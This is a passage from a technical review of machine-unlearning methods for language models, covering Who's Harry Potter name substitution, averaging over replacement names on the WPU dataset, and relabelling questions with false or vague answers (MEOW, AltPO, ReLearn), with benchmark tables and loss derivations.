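To grade a completion, GPT-4 checked it for references not already in the prompt. Its categories were unique details and typical themes, which count toward the score, and possible lucky guesses and no sign of familiarity, which do not.

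The score's scale is unclear. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, reran the test and treated the score as a number from 0 to 5 for each response. If that is right, the original model's average of 0.290 comes to 87 points over 300 prompts. A completion with a unique detail earns five points, so at most 17 completions contained one. If the score is instead a fraction of the maximum, up to 87 completions could have contained one. The second reading fits better with a model that readily supplies names such as Gringotts and Dumbledore.

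GPT-4 wrote the dictionary, wrote the test prompts and graded the answers, so anything it tended to miss could have gone unnoticed at all three stages. Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4's grading inaccurate. They used the grades to search for good settings, then inspected the final model's completions by hand.

A more basic objection, from Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, is that a high score requires text containing Harry Potter terms, which the training teaches the model to avoid. A model could get a low score on this test, which would suggest successful unlearning, and still be able to answer questions about the plot.

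A smaller test uses token probabilities instead of finished text. Eldan and Russinovich chose 30 prompts where the next token would reveal knowledge of the books, and sorted the likely tokens by hand into specific and generic ones. The score is the total probability of the specific tokens, averaged over the prompts. It can detect knowledge that doesn't show in the model's most likely token, but it only measures the next token, not longer text.

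### Results

The last column of the table shows a model trained with the dictionary alone, equivalent to setting α to zero. Eldan and Russinovich searched for the settings that gave the best benchmark scores while matching the combined method's familiarity score.

| | Before | 20 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps | Dictionary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.007 | matched |
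| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.006 | not given |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.416 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

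Familiarity on completions fell by 98 per cent, mostly in the first 20 steps, when scores on three of the seven benchmarks rose. Lynch and colleagues measured a drop of 77 per cent with their own version of the test.

After 80 steps, the completion score stopped falling, but benchmark scores kept falling and some individual predictions kept changing. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 at the start to 0.08 at step 80 and zero at step 120, by which time the probability of "the" had reached 0.57.

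In another published example, Harry climbs the headmaster's tower to tell something to a "Professor" whose name the model must predict. The original model divides its probability between "D" and "McG", the beginnings of Dumbledore and McGonagall. At step 20, the most likely token is "S", possibly the start of Snape. This looks like the problem in which "Hermione" replaces "Ron", but by step 120 "S" has gone too, and the probability is spread over the beginnings of many other names.

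The finished model doesn't describe Harry consistently. In one sample he is a British actor, writer and director. In another, an example from Microsoft, he is a 25-year-old Australian with type 1 diabetes. Eldan and Russinovich attribute these inventions to Llama 2's own tendency to make up answers about unfamiliar people. A few completions do seem influenced by the dictionary. When a prompt describes the wizards' bank run by goblins, the model calls it "the Academy of Magic", which is close to the substitute for Hogwarts.

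The dictionary clearly accounts for most of the forgetting. It can match the combined method's familiarity score by itself, while the reinforced model alone did not come close. Adding reinforcement reduces the damage to other abilities. The combined method lowered scores on the seven benchmarks by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the dictionary alone. Some differences on individual benchmarks are too small to mean much. For example, OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so the combined method's loss there is five answers.

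The largest gap is on WinoGrande, where the dictionary alone lost about 5 points and the combined method lost less than 1. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a blank in a sentence refers to. Labels that confuse one character with another might well damage that ability, but Eldan and Russinovich do not investigate the cause.

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* cites the ablation as one reason for leaving the reinforced model out of its version of the method. The paper uses its own implementation because the original code was not available. When a reader asked about the code online, Eldan and Russinovich's side replied that it was not public but could be obtained by email.

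General benchmarks can also miss damage close to the target. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search for differences between a model before and after unlearning Harry Potter. The search found almost no differences on questions about personality or common misconceptions. But the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got roles wrong on prompts about other named people and things. The effect was mild. The best description of the difference told the two models' outputs apart with an AUC of 0.644, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

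### Leaks that the developers found

Eldan and Russinovich report a small number of leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the finished model still lists Hogwarts first, but places it in a "Harry Hex" series and credits the books to Sarah Pinborough. When asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, it answers "Mudblood", as the original model does.

"Who's Harry Potter?" describes all the leaks as knowledge that someone could get from Wikipedia without reading the novels. It suggests that they occurred because the forget set left out material beyond the books, such as merchandise and the theme park. This explanation is not very convincing for "Mudblood", which the novels use repeatedly.

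Whether the name comes before or after the prediction point may matter more. Substitution changes a prediction by changing the names that come before it. A request for fictional schools contains no name to replace, so the translated prompt is identical to the original and the model's prediction stays the same. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* illustrates the same weakness with the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. Replacing his name works for "Wattenbach was born in", but not for a sentence that starts with Germany and ends with his name. The paper proposes rewriting such passages in the style of Wikipedia, where the subject usually comes first.

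Eldan and Russinovich warn that the model may also forget too much, losing what it learned from encyclopedia articles about the series. They expect that further training on those articles would restore this knowledge, but they did not test this. Some loss of this kind was to be expected, since their forget set included machine-written entries in the style of a wiki. Microsoft lists knowledge from Wikipedia among what the released model is supposed to have lost.

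### Finding the terms without GPT-4

GPT-4 already knew the Harry Potter books, which probably helped it recognise their vocabulary. It would not have that advantage with a private document or an obscure novel. Eldan and Russinovich say that in early experiments, GPT-4 could still extract useful terms from unfamiliar text. They also suggest finding unusual phrases by counting how often short sequences of words occur. They acknowledge that neither method helps much with non-fiction that has few distinctive names.

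*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes PERMU, a method that needs no substitutes. For a question such as "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", PERMU adds random noise to the embeddings of "Prince Charles". The model can then no longer retrieve the fact, and its top predictions become words that fit only the grammar and context. PERMU subtracts the original predictions from the noisy ones, which makes the true answer and its close alternatives less likely, and trains the model toward the result.

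Wang and colleagues chose where to add the noise by measuring how strongly the model's predictions depended on each token. The predictions depended most on the tokens naming the subject, which supports replacing names. But noise only hides who the subject is, while a substitute such as "Jon" gives the model an ordinary person to write about.

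## Averaging over many replacement names

If "Jon" is the only substitute for Harry's name and the original model guesses that Jon studied law in Leeds, training on its predictions teaches the new model to guess the same about Harry. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Yujian Liu and three colleagues instead use many substitutes at once and justify this with a causal account of what changing a name does.

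Liu and colleagues also have a narrower aim than Eldan and Russinovich. For example, the Wikipedia page of the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach mentions that he was born in Rantzau, in Holstein. Liu and colleagues want the model to forget where Wattenbach was born but still know where Rantzau is, a task they call targeted unlearning. Their method suits this task because it replaces only Wattenbach's name and leaves "Rantzau" and every other name on the page unchanged.

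### Knowledge as a common cause

The causal account has three variables. X is the text so far, for example "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of". Y is the text that comes next, here "Rantzau". E is the set of facts about Wattenbach, in this case just his birth year and birthplace.

The facts affect both parts of the sentence. The writer put "1819" in X because Wattenbach was born that year, and "Rantzau" in Y because he was born there. E is therefore a confounder, a common cause that links the year to the town although neither causes the other. X also affects Y directly, since a town's name has to follow "in the town of" whoever the sentence is about. Liu and colleagues want to keep this direct effect and remove the link through E.

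To separate the two, they imagine worlds in which Wattenbach lived a different life. In the actual world, the facts are (1819, Rantzau). In another, they might be (1923, New York). The backdoor formula, a standard tool of causal inference, averages the predictions over all these worlds:

$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The "do" means that someone sets the text to x by hand instead of finding it in a document. The ordinary conditional probability is almost the same sum:

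$$p(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e \mid X=x)$$

Only the weights differ. Suppose the two worlds above are the only ones and are equally likely. A truthful document that gives Wattenbach's birth year as 1819 must come from the actual world, so that world gets all the weight and the next word is "Rantzau". But if someone typed "1819" without regard to the facts, the year is no evidence about Wattenbach's life, so each world keeps a weight of one half and "New York" is as likely as "Rantzau". *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) makes the same change of weights in a model that handles images, where the problem is that features of chairs become linked to tables because the two often appear together.

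### Borrowing other people's lives

The formula needs predictions from worlds that do not exist, and the model has read documents only from this one. Liu and colleagues fill the gap with other people. If Wattenbach had lived the life of someone called Paul Marston, a text about him would read like a text about Marston with the name changed. For each replacement name, they take three steps:

1. Change the name in the text, which becomes "Paul Marston was born in 1819 in the town of".
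2. Add the instruction "Complete the following passage about Paul Marston" and record the original model's next-token probabilities.
3. At each place where the page mentions Wattenbach, move any probability on Marston's name back to Wattenbach's.

The instruction is there because the altered text can mix details about two people. The year 1819 still refers to Wattenbach, and enough such details might let the model recognise him under another name. When Liu and colleagues left the instruction out, the unlearned model invented more answers and was less resistant to attacks.

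Changing the name back follows from the causal account, since in the imagined worlds, Wattenbach has a different life but the same name. It also deals with the "Hi, my name is Jon" problem, because the target after "my name is" becomes "Harry" again. A program finds the places where the name should change by working out which words refer to the same person. Without this step, the model confused Dany Robin with Donald Trump.

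They repeat the procedure with 20 names and average the results with equal weights to get the teacher distribution. The student, a copy of the model, is then given the original Wikipedia page with an instruction naming Wattenbach, and trained to minimise the KL divergence between the teacher's prediction and its own at every token. This took less than ten minutes on two GPUs.

With q<sub>i</sub> for the distribution from the i-th name, q̄ for the average of all N and p for the student's distribution, the divergence has a useful property:

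$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p) + \text{constant}$$

The constant does not depend on the student, so imitating the average amounts to imitating all 20 distributions at once. The student trains on 20 conflicting accounts of the same man and learns the best compromise between them. Ye and colleagues found that even a small proportion of conflicting passages can weaken unlearning when the aim is to teach false facts, but here the conflict keeps the student from learning any one false biography.

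In theory, the derivation gives equal weight to the lives of all real people, but in practice the 20 names are random ones from GPT-4, such as Elsa Nordström, Moshe Itzik and Heinrich Pfeiffer. Liu and colleagues chose obscure names because they worked better. The model probably has no information about most of them, so the teacher averages guesses about unfamiliar names instead of facts about real people. That may well be closer to how a model would respond about Wattenbach if it had never been trained on text about him.

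However, such a model would still predict a German birthplace for Wilhelm Wattenbach because the name sounds German. Only about six of the 20 replacement names sound German, so averaging over them removes part of this clue. In their TOFU experiments, Liu and colleagues were more careful with book titles, replacing *Shale Stories* with titles like *Slate Tales* so that the model could still infer the subject from the title.

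### When the sentence runs the other way

The account assumes that the text so far influences what follows, and not the reverse. It also assumes that all other facts stay fixed while the facts of Wattenbach's life vary.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the assumption that X determines Y fails. The text "Germany is the birth country of" is followed by "Wattenbach". The writer probably had Wattenbach in mind and chose "Germany" because of him, so Y determined X. Replacing "Germany" with another country would not change whom the sentence was about, so the backdoor formula estimates the wrong quantity in this case.

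The procedure would also go wrong. There is no name to change before the prediction, so all 20 versions of the text are identical apart from the added instruction. An instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston could easily make the model predict "Paul Marston", and the last step would move that probability to "Wilhelm Wattenbach". Training would then reward the student for completing the sentence correctly.

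The proposed remedy is to rewrite such passages in the style of Wikipedia, and the rewritten text does not have to be true. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write fictitious biographies of the people to be forgotten, ran the same procedure on them, and got almost as much forgetting as with the real pages. This makes the remedy plausible, but they did not test it on reversed sentences. Other methods also have trouble here. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports that several unlearned models stayed close to the original model when prompts left out the person's usual name.

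The same sentence also partly conflicts with the assumption of fixed facts. If Wattenbach had been born in New York, a list of historians born in Germany would be one name shorter, so a fact about Germany would change too. This hardly matters for an obscure scholar, but it would for a celebrity, because facts about celebrities are connected to facts about many other people and places. Liu and colleagues left famous people out of their dataset for this reason.

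### The Wikipedia Person Unlearning dataset

The dataset (WPU) covers 100 real people who are much less famous than those in RWKU, with Wikipedia pages that had fewer than 2,000 views a month. GPT-4 wrote up to 20 questions about each person from their page. To ensure there was something to unlearn about each person, Liu and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama 2 7B chat could answer without seeing the page, and only people with at least four such questions.

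| Type of question | Number | Example of subject |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | 476 | Wattenbach's position at Berlin |
| Hard-retain | 1,826 | Rantzau, which his page links to |
| General-retain | 493 | Elon Musk |

The hard-retain questions are the best test of targeted unlearning because their subjects appear in the same document as the facts the model should forget. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) later used WPU with Llama 3.1 8B and added questions about people and things only indirectly connected to the target.

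WPU has no retrained model for comparison, as *FIT to Forget* (2026) notes. Liu and colleagues instead score how well a model forgets, what else it still knows, whether its answers make sense, how often it admits ignorance instead of inventing something, and how well the forgetting survives attacks. One of their tables gives GPT-4's ratings of several methods, from 0 to 1:

| Method | Facts protected | Quality of answers | Says the information is unavailable |
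|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Instruction to act as if ignorant | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Deliberate imagination | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Original name replacement | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| One name, with the new steps | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Twenty names, with the new steps | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues state that the averaged method answered over 90 per cent of the forget questions by indicating that the information was unavailable. The table's figure is lower, at 84 per cent, perhaps because it comes from a run with a different number of people to forget. By either figure, the method far outperformed the original on this measure. Their version of the original omits the reinforced model, so they are comparing two ways of changing names.

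For example, after the original name replacement, the model described Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet, as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer. With one replacement name and the new steps, it called him a Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher. With 20 names, it apologised and said it could not find any information on him, but it could still name wool and silk among the industries of Montevarchi, a town linked from his page. After gradient ascent, the model's answer about the town mostly repeated the word "Vargese".

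The averaged method also needed no retain set. Gradient ascent and NPO used the pages of 100 other people to limit damage to the model, but still scored worse on other knowledge. The averaged method caused some loss too, which Liu and colleagues suggest may come from interactions between different pieces of knowledge in the model.

In the table, the instruction to act as if ignorant looks about as good as averaging, but a model given that instruction also refused to name the reality show that Donald Trump hosted. Its forgetting score fell from 83 to 5 out of 100 when Liu and colleagues put up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people before the question. The averaging method's score stayed at about 87.

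They also tried a stronger attack, which adds optimised vectors to the question to make the model begin with an agreeable reply. The averaged method fell to 75.8, only a point above the original name replacement at 74.8. The improved steps therefore made much more difference to ordinary questions than to the strongest attack. Asking the questions in Spanish or French made little difference, and neither did using nicknames, although only nine of the 100 people had one.

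### Why more names produce fewer inventions

To isolate the effect of averaging, Liu and colleagues varied only the number of names. They tested each number in 30 runs, using five pairs of people and six sets of replacement names. With more names, the student invented fewer answers, its overall score rose, and fewer runs went badly wrong. The student learned to admit ignorance even though its training text was a Wikipedia page that contained no questions or refusals.

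The explanation is that averaging flattens the distribution. Suppose the question is "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?" and the original model gives these invented probabilities for the first word of its answer under three replacement names:

| First word | Marston | Pfeiffer | Nordström | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Kassel | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
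| Uppsala | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| I (as in "I could not find") | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All others | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With any one name, the most likely answer is a town, but averaging the predictions over many names makes the admission of ignorance the most likely answer. Different names lead to different towns, so averaging lowers each town's probability. If each of 20 names gave a different town a probability of 0.60, each town's average would be about 0.03. The admission keeps its probability because it is the same answer for every name.

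The result also depends on how often the original model answers that it doesn't know. If the model always guessed, the average would include no such answers. Llama 2 chat often answers that it has no information about someone, and Liu and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3 8B.

On TOFU, the flattening becomes a disadvantage. In the test with 10 per cent of the authors, the one-name and 20-name versions both reached the highest forget quality without a retain set, but one name did better than 20. Most other methods, including the original name replacement, stayed below the 0.05 threshold. On the 5 per cent set, NPO had higher forget quality than either version but lower utility.

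Using one replacement name gives higher forget quality than averaging over 20 because its truth ratios are more like those of a model that has never seen the invented authors. The truth ratio is close to 1 when a model assigns similar likelihood to the true answer and the false ones, and averaging over 20 names produces many such ratios. A model that has never seen the authors still strongly favours some answers because of the wording of the question or the sound of a name. Sometimes it happens to favour the true answer and sometimes a false one, so its ratios are more extreme, as are those of the one-name version. This similarity raises forget quality even when the one-name version confidently makes up answers.

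Changing the number of names can therefore shift an unlearned model between admitting ignorance and resembling a retrained model, but this does not settle which it should do.

Part of the lead over the original method on TOFU may come from a change other than averaging. The original method does not train on the tokens inside a name. Liu and colleagues fixed this by having the teacher predict the rest of the name after a different beginning, for example the second word of *Shale Stories* after "Slate". This fix is useful even with a single replacement name.

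### Later tests and alternatives

An outside test gave much less favourable results. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that name replacement adds false connections to a model's knowledge and leaves the true ones in place. Using pairs of people from WPU, they had Llama 3.1 8B write passages about unrelated people, put the target's name into the passages, and trained a student model on them. The student admitted ignorance on only 9 per cent of open questions. It gave Varchi's birthplace as New York City and placed Rantzau in New York State.

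Closed questions revealed more. The student answered "yes" to every yes/no question about the target, so it confirmed the true birthplace and every false one. On multiple-choice questions with five options, it picked the right answer 37 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent before unlearning but above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. For one pair of people, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

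These results are weaker evidence against averaging than against replacing names in general. Sun and colleagues use the label that Liu and colleagues gave to their one-name version, and each of their passages follows one substitute person. They also suggest that a model trained on enough different false passages would lose the true connection, because that is easier than memorising every alternative. Averaging over names is an easy way to add some of that variety. But they found that more passages made the student more likely to answer "yes" to everything, and nobody has tested the 20-name version on their yes/no questions.

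Sun and colleagues' own method produces the flat distribution directly. They write 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person and train the model to give every option the same probability. The trained model admitted ignorance on 93 per cent of open questions, although the training contained no refusals, and its multiple-choice accuracy fell to 19 per cent, about the level of guessing. This supports the idea that flattening the distribution leads to admissions of ignorance, but the 93 per cent is partly a result of tuning, because they adjusted the learning rate until the model refused. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related subjects also dropped, from 77 to 63 per cent.

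Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, use causal ideas to edit answers instead of names. They break each answer into separate facts, remove the smallest set that would reveal what the model should forget, and have the model write a new answer from the rest. They then train the model to prefer the new answer to the old one. If a question already says where an author was born and the answer adds the parents' occupations, only the occupations need to be removed. The model can therefore still say something useful where the 20-name average would tend toward "I could not find any information". Cong and colleagues use their causal diagram only to guide the design and do not claim that it recovers the model's real causal structure. They report better forgetting and retention on TOFU than several other methods, but did not compare their method with averaging over names.

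## Relabelling questions with plausible false answers

Changing names suits a forget set made of passages, such as novels or Wikipedia pages. When the forget set consists of questions and answers, a more direct approach is to keep each question and train the model on a different answer. The developer then chooses the whole reply and does not have to match tokens between two versions of a text.

Existing methods differ in how well the new answer fits the question. Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, has a father who is a civil engineer and a mother who is unemployed. A question about her parents' occupations could get any of these labels (only the third comes from a real experiment):

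| Kind of label | Example |
|---|---|
| Random | China has a very large population. |
| Inverted fact | Her father is a pilot and her mother runs a bakery. |
| Alternative in the model's own words | Her father works as a florist and her mother is a renowned chef. |
| Vague | Her parents pursued careers in their respective fields. |

The methods also differ in whether they only make the new answer more likely or also make the old one less likely. This choice can matter more than the wording of the label.

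### Answers to other questions

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) combine gradient ascent with training on random answers. Their loss has three weighted terms. The first is gradient ascent on the old answer. The second is cross-entropy averaged over a set of answers to unrelated questions, so the model has no single false answer to learn. The third is a KL divergence from the original model's predictions on ordinary text. They reasoned that the mismatched answers would help break the link between the question and its old answer, and that training on grammatical sentences would preserve the model's language ability.

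When Yao and colleagues trained models to unlearn harmful replies, adding the random answers improved an automatic quality score for replies to ordinary questions in all three models tested. On the harmful questions, the random answers led the small OPT-1.3B model to produce varied text instead of repeated characters, but they made Llama 2 7B's text more repetitive.

Yao and colleagues also unlearned the first Harry Potter novel after fine-tuning models on it. Before unlearning, Llama 2 leaked the text on 81 per cent of prompts. Gradient ascent reduced this to zero, and the version with random answers reduced it to 1 per cent, but both models then mostly repeated a single character, so training on random answers had not produced useful replacement answers. Yao and colleagues accept this result because they consider giving no answer better than giving a wrong one. They criticise Eldan and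 Russinovich's model for describing Harry Potter as an actor.

Random labels are still used because they take almost no effort to produce. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, train a model on either random labels or refusals, using a method designed for a long series of unlearning requests.

### Inverted facts

In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use false answers that fit the question. They give GPT-4 each question with its old answer and ask for several answers that differ from it factually. They expect training on many contradictory versions of a fact to lower the model's confidence in the version it learned before.

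Before training, they score each candidate by how well the model can already reproduce it. They cut the candidate off at successive points, let the model finish it, and measure how many words match. Llama 2 did best when trained on the candidates with the highest scores, and the smaller Phi-1.5 did best on those with the lowest. On TOFU's 5 per cent forget set, this selection raised Llama 2's forget quality from 0.71 with randomly chosen candidates to 0.87. On the 10 per cent set, the gain was smaller, from 0.59 to 0.63.

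Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on the chosen answers, with no penalty on the old answer and no retain set. Utility on the 10 per cent set fell from 0.62 to 0.51. The unlearned model's answers can also sound very certain. When asked whether the invented author Moshe Ben-David had written any non-fiction, the original model replied that this was unclear. After unlearning, the model stated that he was exclusively a playwright and had never written any. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lead a model to make up more information.

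*LUNE* (2025) describes a similar method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Its labels include false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", and denials, such as "The capital of France is not Paris". Denials have the disadvantage of keeping the old answer in the training text.

### Alternatives in the model's own words

Mekala and colleagues' method, alternate preference optimization (AltPO), has the model write its own false answers. The prompt shows the question and the old answer, then asks for another version with different but plausible facts. It contains no worked examples, because Mekala and colleagues found that examples biased the results. They sample five alternatives for each question. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the model proposed:

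- a florist and a renowned chef
- a renowned chef and a leading scientist (twice)
- a dentist and a financial advisor
- an audiologist and a veterinarian

The training loss is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to make a model prefer one answer to another. For a question x and an answer y, let r be the change in the answer's log-probability since unlearning began:

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

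The loss for one alternative is then

$$L = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(\text{new}) - r(\text{old})\,]\big) \;-\; w \ln p_{\text{now}}(\text{retain answer})$$

In the first term, r(new) rewards the model for making the florist and the chef more likely, and r(old) rewards it for making the civil engineer less likely. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the training signal fades as the gap between the two answers grows. The second term, weighted by w, is ordinary cross-entropy on questions about other authors. It is meant to stop the model from inventing facts about people outside the forget set, which happened when Jin and colleagues tried a similar method without this term.

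With β = 0.1, the first term starts at 13.9, because neither answer's probability has changed yet. If the new answer becomes ten times as likely and the old one a thousand times less likely, the difference in brackets is 2.3 + 6.9 = 9.2 and the term falls to 6.7. The push to widen that difference is then 57 per cent of its initial strength. NPO uses the same formula without r(new), so it gives the model no answer to move toward.

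### Results and two new measures

Mekala and colleagues added two measures of the text a model generates. One, forget utility, is the GPT-4o mini judge's score for how sensibly the model answers forget-set questions. A coherent refusal passes, but an answer that changes the author's name fails.

Cleanness indistinguishability compares the unlearned model's text with the retrained model's. A classifier estimates the probability that each answer is not gibberish, and the statistical test used for forget quality compares the two sets of estimates. The measure is meant to detect a privacy risk. If a model writes nonsense only about certain people, anyone can work out whose data the developer removed.

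These are the results for Llama 2 on TOFU's 10 per cent forget set, averaged over three runs:

| | Forget quality | Cleanness indistinguishability | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 0.64 | 0.20 |
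| Refusal training | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−26</sup> | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |

AltPO is the only method in the table that does well on all four measures. Gradient ascent has a higher forget utility, but it forgot very little. AltPO lost points mainly because it sometimes slightly changed an author's name. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the unlearned model answered that her father was a well-known actor and her mother a military officer. Neither occupation was among the five alternatives, so the model had learned to invent an answer instead of memorising one.

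The cleanness result is less secure than it looks in the table. The test is so sensitive that the model fails it even before unlearning, although the judge found all of that model's answers sensible. With Llama 3.2 3B, AltPO still passed on forget quality, at 0.51, but failed on cleanness, at 2.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The classifier's average score was 0.89 for AltPO's answers and 0.95 for the retrained model's, which was enough of a gap to distinguish the two.

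*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports lower scores for AltPO in a later test on the same forget set, with a forget quality of 0.58 and a utility of 0.56, even though these come from the best of five runs. TOFU tests a model on the questions used in training, which may inflate the scores of any method that relabels those questions. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses reworded questions for this reason.

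### Why a new answer is not enough

Mekala and colleagues' most informative experiment removes parts of the loss. Each version below trains on the same five alternatives:

| Training | Forget quality | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the alternatives | 2.2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.97 |
| Preference loss without the old answer | 2.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.98 |
| Cross-entropy on the alternatives, gradient ascent on the old answer | 0.14 | 0.48 |
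| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 |

After training on the alternative answers alone, the model gave sensible answers nearly every time but was almost as easy to distinguish from the retrained model as before. Adding a penalty on the old answer made the two models harder to distinguish.

The wording of the answers suggests one reason. The old answer has Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father "working as a civil engineer and her mother being unemployed". An alternative has him "working as a florist and her mother being a renowned chef". Training on the alternative makes "florist" more likely after "working as a", and so makes "civil" less likely there. But the rest of the alternative follows "florist", so training on it doesn't directly lower the probability of "engineer" after "civil", or of "unemployed" at the end of the old answer. A penalty on the old answer applies to all these words.

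Training also pushes "civil" down less once "florist" is likely, and "civil" may still be far more likely than any occupation except "florist". Suppose "civil" starts with a probability of 0.9 and "baker" with 0.001. If "florist" rises to 0.99 and the other two shrink in proportion, "civil" ends at 0.009 and "baker" at 0.00001. The model now answers "florist", but it still assigns "civil" 900 times the probability of "baker". TOFU's truth ratio detects this because it uses false answers that the training did not promote for comparison.

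Studies of how models learn new facts also find that old knowledge can survive when the model no longer uses it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on repeated statements of one fact after another. After later training, the model could no longer answer questions about some earlier facts, but statements of those facts kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability they had gained when the model first learned them. When it failed, it usually gave the newest fact instead.

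*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that the old knowledge can become usable again. A model recalled 87 per cent of a set of facts before fine-tuning on new ones. In one comparison, it recalled 73 per cent afterwards, but removing a single direction, roughly one shared pattern in its internal numbers, brought recall back to 88 per cent. The new facts did not contradict the old ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on false answers to the same question.

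Gu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since they reached a forget quality of 0.63 without penalising the old answer, possibly because they trained for longer. Their published settings imply about 30 training examples for each question in the 10 per cent set, compared with 10 in Mekala and colleagues' experiments. Gu and colleagues also used no retain set, and the drop in utility to 0.51 shows that training affected much more than the model's answers to the forget set. Enough training on false answers may erase the old answer, with more damage to the rest of the model, but neither group tested this.

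The form of the penalty on the old answer also matters. Combining cross-entropy on the alternatives with gradient ascent on the old answer initially updates the model in the same way as AltPO's preference loss. Unlike AltPO's updates, however, the gradient ascent updates don't shrink as training continues, which probably explains why this version gave sensible answers only about half the time.

### How many alternatives to use

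A model trained on one false answer may repeat it with confidence, which spreads misinformation. Mekala and colleagues therefore varied the number of alternatives while keeping the total amount of training the same. They also measured confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answers on the forget set:

| Alternatives per question | Forget quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
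| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.89 |

The model's confidence falls steadily as the number of alternatives rises. Mekala and colleagues suggest that a system could use this low confidence to filter out uncertain answers before a user sees them. But a very unsure model no longer resembles the retrained one, which may be why forget quality drops at ten alternatives, as it did with averaging over 20 names. Confidence cannot fully explain forget quality, since the model trained on one alternative is closest to the retrained model in confidence but has the lowest forget quality.

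A single alternative may work poorly partly because the model that writes it has the true answer in its prompt and can reveal some of it. Mekala and colleagues also tried alternatives from a Llama 2 model that had never been exposed to the invented authors. With one alternative per question, this raised forget quality from 0.06 to 0.44. With five, forget quality was similar for both sources (0.71 and 0.74), possibly because several different answers make up for one that reveals part of the truth.

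Varied alternatives also have a drawback, because those for one question may contradict those for another question about the same author. Ye and colleagues find that many counterfactual tuning methods don't check for such contradictions.

### Vague answers

A vague answer avoids both misinformation and contradiction because it makes no specific claim. Xu and colleagues' method, ReLearn, uses DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite each question in four ways: in different words, with added context, with typing errors, and with a changed logical form. DeepSeek-V3 then writes a relevant but uninformative answer to each version. For example, a question about an invented person's email address gets the reply that she "can be reached through conventional electronic communication channels". A language model also checks the answers and rejects any that introduce new private details.

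Xu and colleagues also turn the answers into unfinished sentences for the model to complete, so that the model does not learn to be vague only when asked a question. They mix in an equal amount of general question-answer data and train on the retain set as well. The loss does not penalise the old answer.

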